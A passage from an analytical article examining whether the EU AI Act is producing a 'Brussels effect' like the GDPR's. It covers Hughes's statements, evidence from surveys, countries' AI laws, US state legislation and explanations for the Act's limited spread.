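Some of these witnesses have ties to the IAPP. Keith Enright, formerly Google's chief privacy officer, told Bloomberg Government that GDPR work had given companies "many of the tools" they needed for later laws, and that this would be true of the AI Act over time. He and Simon McDougall of the data company ZoomInfo, who spoke alongside Hughes in London, had both joined the advisory board of the IAPP's AI centre in 2023.

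Work done to comply with the GDPR does not cover everything the Act requires. Jean-Marc Leclerc of IBM pointed out that the Act's data governance requirements apply to any data, personal or not. Francesco Marzoni of Ikea's largest retailer said that managing suppliers had been hard under the GDPR and was now harder, because AI models keep changing after a company has bought them. Nasimova warned of "a double-whammy" for firms that had never had to comply with the GDPR and would have to start from scratch. Probably few deployers are in that position, since a company that uses AI to judge people in the EU will almost always be processing personal data already. The warning matters more for start-ups whose products use no personal data.

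### What small firms can afford

Hughes's remedy is easiest for organisations that already have specialists to retrain. Fuelle and Sentinella observe that large companies can divide AI governance among several people, while smaller ones will look for someone who can cover all of it, the kind of person Hughes calls a unicorn.

They will also have less money to pay for one. According to Kanthasamy and colleagues, the median privacy budget was $50,000 in organisations with fewer than 100 employees and around $2 million in those with more than 80,000. Across all sizes, 64% of respondents called their AI governance budget insufficient. Organisations with annual revenue below $100 million made up 20% of the sample but 39% of those not working on AI governance. Some of them had no need to, since small organisations were less likely to use AI.

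In the discussion after Hughes's statement, participants worried that the cost of expertise might lead small companies to avoid compliance altogether, and called for accessible guidance and testing frameworks. Andrea Isoni gave similar reasons for companies' slow progress in an interview for the conference organiser IRM UK. He said they don't know how to govern AI cheaply, whether their AI projects will pay off, or how to divide responsibility with the vendor. Training an employee helps with governing AI cheaply. To divide responsibility, a small lender depends heavily on its vendor for clear instructions and a contract that sets out each party's duties.

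## Does Hughes expect other countries to follow the Act?

Hughes has made no forecast, but his two descriptions of the Act's influence abroad seem to conflict. In March 2025 he told the British parliamentarians that "clearly, the EU AI Act is having a significant influence", according to the APPG AI transcript. Eleven months later, on the panel in India, he said the Act "has not taken off around the world" and "we don't see a Brussels effect happening on AI", according to Digital Watch.

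### What the Brussels effect is

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules for the rest of the world without negotiating them. Roccia reported that she spoke about it at the IAPP's 2024 summit in Washington, so Hughes probably knew the idea behind the term.

The effect can be de facto or de jure. It is de facto when companies choose to apply EU rules outside the EU, without other governments requiring it. A foreign company must meet European rules to sell to European customers, and if making a separate European version costs more than making everything to the stricter standard, it will sell the stricter version everywhere. The effect is de jure when other governments pass laws that resemble the EU's.

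Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, give five conditions for the Brussels effect. The EU needs a large market, the capacity to regulate it and a willingness to set strict standards. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, explains the other two. "Inelasticity" means that producers cannot easily take their business elsewhere, and "non-divisibility" means that they find it difficult or expensive to treat the EU separately from other markets.

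Countries often copy EU laws because companies have already adapted to them. According to Brookings' 2022 forecast, *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, multinationals that have standardised on EU rules strongly oppose conflicting rules elsewhere, which encourages other countries to pass similar laws. Governments may also copy a law because they respect the EU as a regulator or want something in return. Many governments that copied the GDPR wanted to keep personal data flowing between their countries and the EU.

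### Did he change his mind?

When Hughes denied in India that there was a Brussels effect, he was talking about legislation, the de jure effect. Just before the denial, he said that over 120 countries had privacy laws and that many of these had "genealogical lines that point back to the GDPR". He then said "we haven't seen that in AI yet", which leaves open whether it will happen later.

It is less clear what Hughes meant by "influence" in London. He was describing dozens or perhaps hundreds of AI policy proposals around the world. He followed his remark about the Act with "but" and then mentioned laws in American states and a "major standard underway" in South Korea. He may have meant that the Act was shaping what legislators and companies discussed, though they were also producing their own rules.

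Janine McKelvey of BT gave an example of this kind of influence at the same meeting. The Act showed her what the EU considered high, medium and low risk, so she used it to build a framework, which she called a "scarecrow". BT deals with laws in 180 countries, so she looks for principles that many of them share. A law can help a company in this way even if no other country copies it.

The two statements are therefore compatible, and Hughes probably meant different things by them. He may also have become more doubtful, since the Commission proposed between the two events to delay the Act's main duties. In London, his colleague Isabelle Roccia expected the EU to "double down" on promoting its regulatory model abroad. But the London transcript is too loosely edited for a single phrase to settle the question.

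### The GDPR as a yardstick

Hughes told the parliamentarians that, according to the research firm Gartner, 10% of the world's population was subject to a comprehensive privacy law in January 2020. The IAPP "redid that research" and found that the figure was 82% in January 2025. He concluded that 72% of the world's population had received a "brand new privacy law" in five years.

Gartner almost certainly used a narrower definition than the one Hughes gave, so some of the apparent increase between the two percentages comes from the change of definition. The places Hughes listed as having such laws in 2020, including the EU, the UK, Japan and Canada, had a little over 9% of the world's population, which accounts for nearly all of Gartner's figure. But Russia, Mexico, Turkey and the Philippines, with about another 6%, also had general data protection laws by then.

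The 82% is also too high if it means people who were already protected. India and the United States together have about 22% of the world's population, so a count that left out both could reach only about 78%. The United States has no comprehensive national privacy law, so the figure must include India, whose 2023 law had not yet taken effect in January 2025.

Privacy law did spread quickly in those years. China and India, which have over a third of the world's people, both passed national laws. However, the number of people living under privacy laws doesn't show how much of each law came from the EU, so Hughes's remark about genealogy is better evidence for his point than his percentages.

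It is also early to compare the AI Act's influence with the GDPR's. When Hughes spoke in India, the AI Act had been in force for eighteen months. At the same point in the GDPR's history, companies did not yet have to comply with it, and California and Brazil had not yet passed the privacy laws that Crum gives as notable examples of its influence. On the other hand, the AI Act had no predecessor like the 1995 EU directive that the GDPR replaced, which had given other countries two decades to get used to the European approach.

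The GDPR's effect on companies is also more mixed than its effect on legislation. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared how 525 popular websites behaved when visited from different countries. On average, they made 50.5% fewer connections to trackers when visited from Germany and Spain than from countries outside the EU. Only 28% showed cookie banners in every country. Many of the rest showed them mainly to Europeans, a pattern the study calls a "Brussels shield" because it protects people in the EU but does little for anyone else.

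### Which countries have copied the Act?

Anda Bologa of CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, found few countries imitating the Act in a survey from about 2025. Peru had two AI laws that echoed the EU's, but analysts doubted that it could enforce them. Norway was adopting the Act itself, which is weak evidence of a Brussels effect because Norway belongs to the EU's single market through a treaty. Switzerland preferred limited changes to its existing laws, while Japan, Singapore and the UK favoured voluntary frameworks or guidance for particular sectors.

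South Korea is the most important case. In December 2024 it passed its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, about a month before Hughes's panel. Like the EU's law, it refers to risk and transparency and places special duties on sensitive systems, which it calls "high-impact". But its enforcement is much weaker. Developers only have to file a risk review with the science ministry, and outside certification is optional. Bologa gives the maximum fine as 30 million won, or about €21,000, a tiny fraction of what the EU can impose.

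Bologa thought that Canada and Brazil were closest to the EU's model, but Canada's bill had already died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Brazil's bill divides AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk. The Senate approved it in late 2024, after industry had succeeded in weakening some of the high-risk provisions, and sent it to the lower house. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) still described Brazil as legislating.

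Schwab and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence, though only on general-purpose AI. They examined twenty jurisdictions that have no developer at the technological frontier, a group that includes the EU but not the United States or China. They looked for rules on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models.

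This supports both of Hughes's statements. Other governments are dealing with many of the same problems as the EU, and the legal concept of "general-purpose AI" comes from the Act, but very few have imposed comparable duties. Kenya and Nigeria might change this, since Schwab and colleagues say the two countries are drafting some of the most demanding provider obligations in the sample.

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) expresses more confidence in the Act's influence and compares its impact to the GDPR's. It also reports critics' concern that European rules may not suit the social norms, economies and enforcement capacity of developing countries. Almada and Radu expected the Act to spread, but worried that countries copying it would adopt its product-safety approach, which they thought protected fundamental rights poorly.

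### Givens's reply

Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology disagreed "a little bit" with Hughes's claim. She pointed out that Colorado had passed a law on high-risk AI and that other states were considering similar ones. She compared new transparency laws in California and New York to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Utah had adopted another idea found in the Act, the regulatory sandbox, which gives companies some leeway while they work out how the rules apply to them.

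Colorado's law had not taken effect when Givens cited it. Legislators passed it in 2024 but later postponed its start from February to June 2026. Utah created a programme of this kind in 2024, the year the EU adopted the Act.

California's law, SB 53, was already in force. In December 2026, Zweifel-Keegan mentioned "copycat laws" in New York and Illinois in *A view from DC*, a column for the IAPP. He grouped all three state laws with the strictest part of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, because they all treat a model as a finished object that can be examined at certain points in its development.

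But New York and Illinois copied California's law, SB 53. Schwab and colleagues also cite a finding that SB 53 and the EU Act differ even in the kinds of harm they cover. SB 53's duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", terms that have no direct equivalent in the EU Act.

Givens acknowledged that Colorado legislators "would never say it is a copycat" and spoke of people learning from each other. Crum calls this "experimentalist governance", in which independent governments facing the same uncertain problem watch one another's efforts and borrow what seems to work. He contrasts it with the Brussels effect, in which the EU leads and others follow. Givens's examples therefore qualify Hughes's claim that the Act has not taken off, but they do little to show a Brussels effect in Bradford's sense.

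### What companies are doing

The Thomson Reuters Foundation studied what nearly 3,000 companies publish about their use of AI. Nearly half of those that cite the Act are based outside the EU, according to Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026), and the United States is the largest source of these, according to an opinion article, The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*

*The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) points out that the Act applies to any provider whose models or systems reach users in the EU. Foreign companies can therefore be legally obliged to follow it, although Euronews says these companies are not. Many of them may simply be preparing to comply with a law that applies to them. The figure is also a share of the companies that cite the Act, and it doesn't show how common such citations are or whether the companies apply the rules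 outside Europe.

The same research suggests that most companies have made little progress. Thomson Reuters reports that 72% conduct no AI impact assessments, but the researchers relied on public information, so some companies may do assessments without publishing them.

Privacy policies show even less sign of a Brussels effect. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies still use the GDPR's terms in them, but only the French company Mistral explicitly mentioned the AI Act. This is a weak test, however, because developers have little reason to discuss the Act in a privacy policy.

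GovAI's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, another forecast from 2022, described a de facto effect as particularly likely among large American companies with high-risk systems. Those companies will provide a better test, but the duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the companies have not yet had to decide whether to follow them worldwide.

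### Why the Act has spread less than the GDPR

Hughes suggested one explanation in India, where he asked Denise Wong of Singapore's data protection authority whether the reason was "the challenge of identifying harm" in advance. The transcript breaks off before he finishes, and because he was asking a question, he may not have been convinced of the explanation himself. Wong replied that every country has its own context, and that what is harmful in India may not be harmful in the United States.

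Crum's analysis gives the idea some support. The GDPR dealt with privacy, which countries had laws on long before the internet, whereas the dangers of AI are much less certain and range from mass unemployment to systems that pursue their own goals. But Crum thinks this uncertainty calls for more government intervention. The uncertainty could explain why countries write different AI laws, but it doesn't explain well why some write none. It also doesn't explain why so few have copied the EU's rules on hiring and credit scoring, where the main harms are familiar.

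American opposition is another possible cause. Nagrath, writing for a Washington think tank, argues that the Act burdens American companies disproportionately and could help China catch up. The Trump administration has backed the interests of American technology companies, and Crum thinks this has reduced the Act's reach. American opposition may discourage governments that want good relations with Washington from following the Act. But Canada's bill died two weeks before Trump returned to office, and American states have continued to legislate on AI. In 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, according to CEPA's *The Washington Effect*.

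Crum found the early signs discouraging in August 2025, three months before the Commission proposed the delay, so the delay can't be the original cause. It could still weaken the Act's influence. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) argues that announcing an ambitious law and then postponing it undermines the EU's credibility, and that other countries may take different approaches. Hughes mentioned the omnibus at the start of the panel but did not connect it to the Act's influence.

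The most convincing explanation is that companies can often treat the EU separately when they sell AI. Schwab and colleagues summarise the argument. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and then had little reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. But once a company has built an AI model, which is the expensive part, it can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full risk assessments and documentation only to its European customers.

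This also helps explain the lack of copied laws. Multinationals that don't adopt the EU's rules worldwide have less reason to want other governments to match those rules. Governments also have less to gain from copying the AI Act than the GDPR. A country with privacy laws close to the GDPR can get easier transfers of personal data from the EU, but matching the AI Act brings no comparable benefit.

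Some products are easier than others to separate by market. Brookings gave the example of LinkedIn, whose recommendation systems draw on a worldwide network of users, which makes a separate European version hard to build. A company that develops CV-screening software for individual employers already makes different models for different jobs and languages, so it could easily skip the costlier EU requirements elsewhere.

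The most advanced general-purpose models may also be hard to split by market. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that developers who sign the EU's code of practice would end up following it everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a different model for each market would be expensive.
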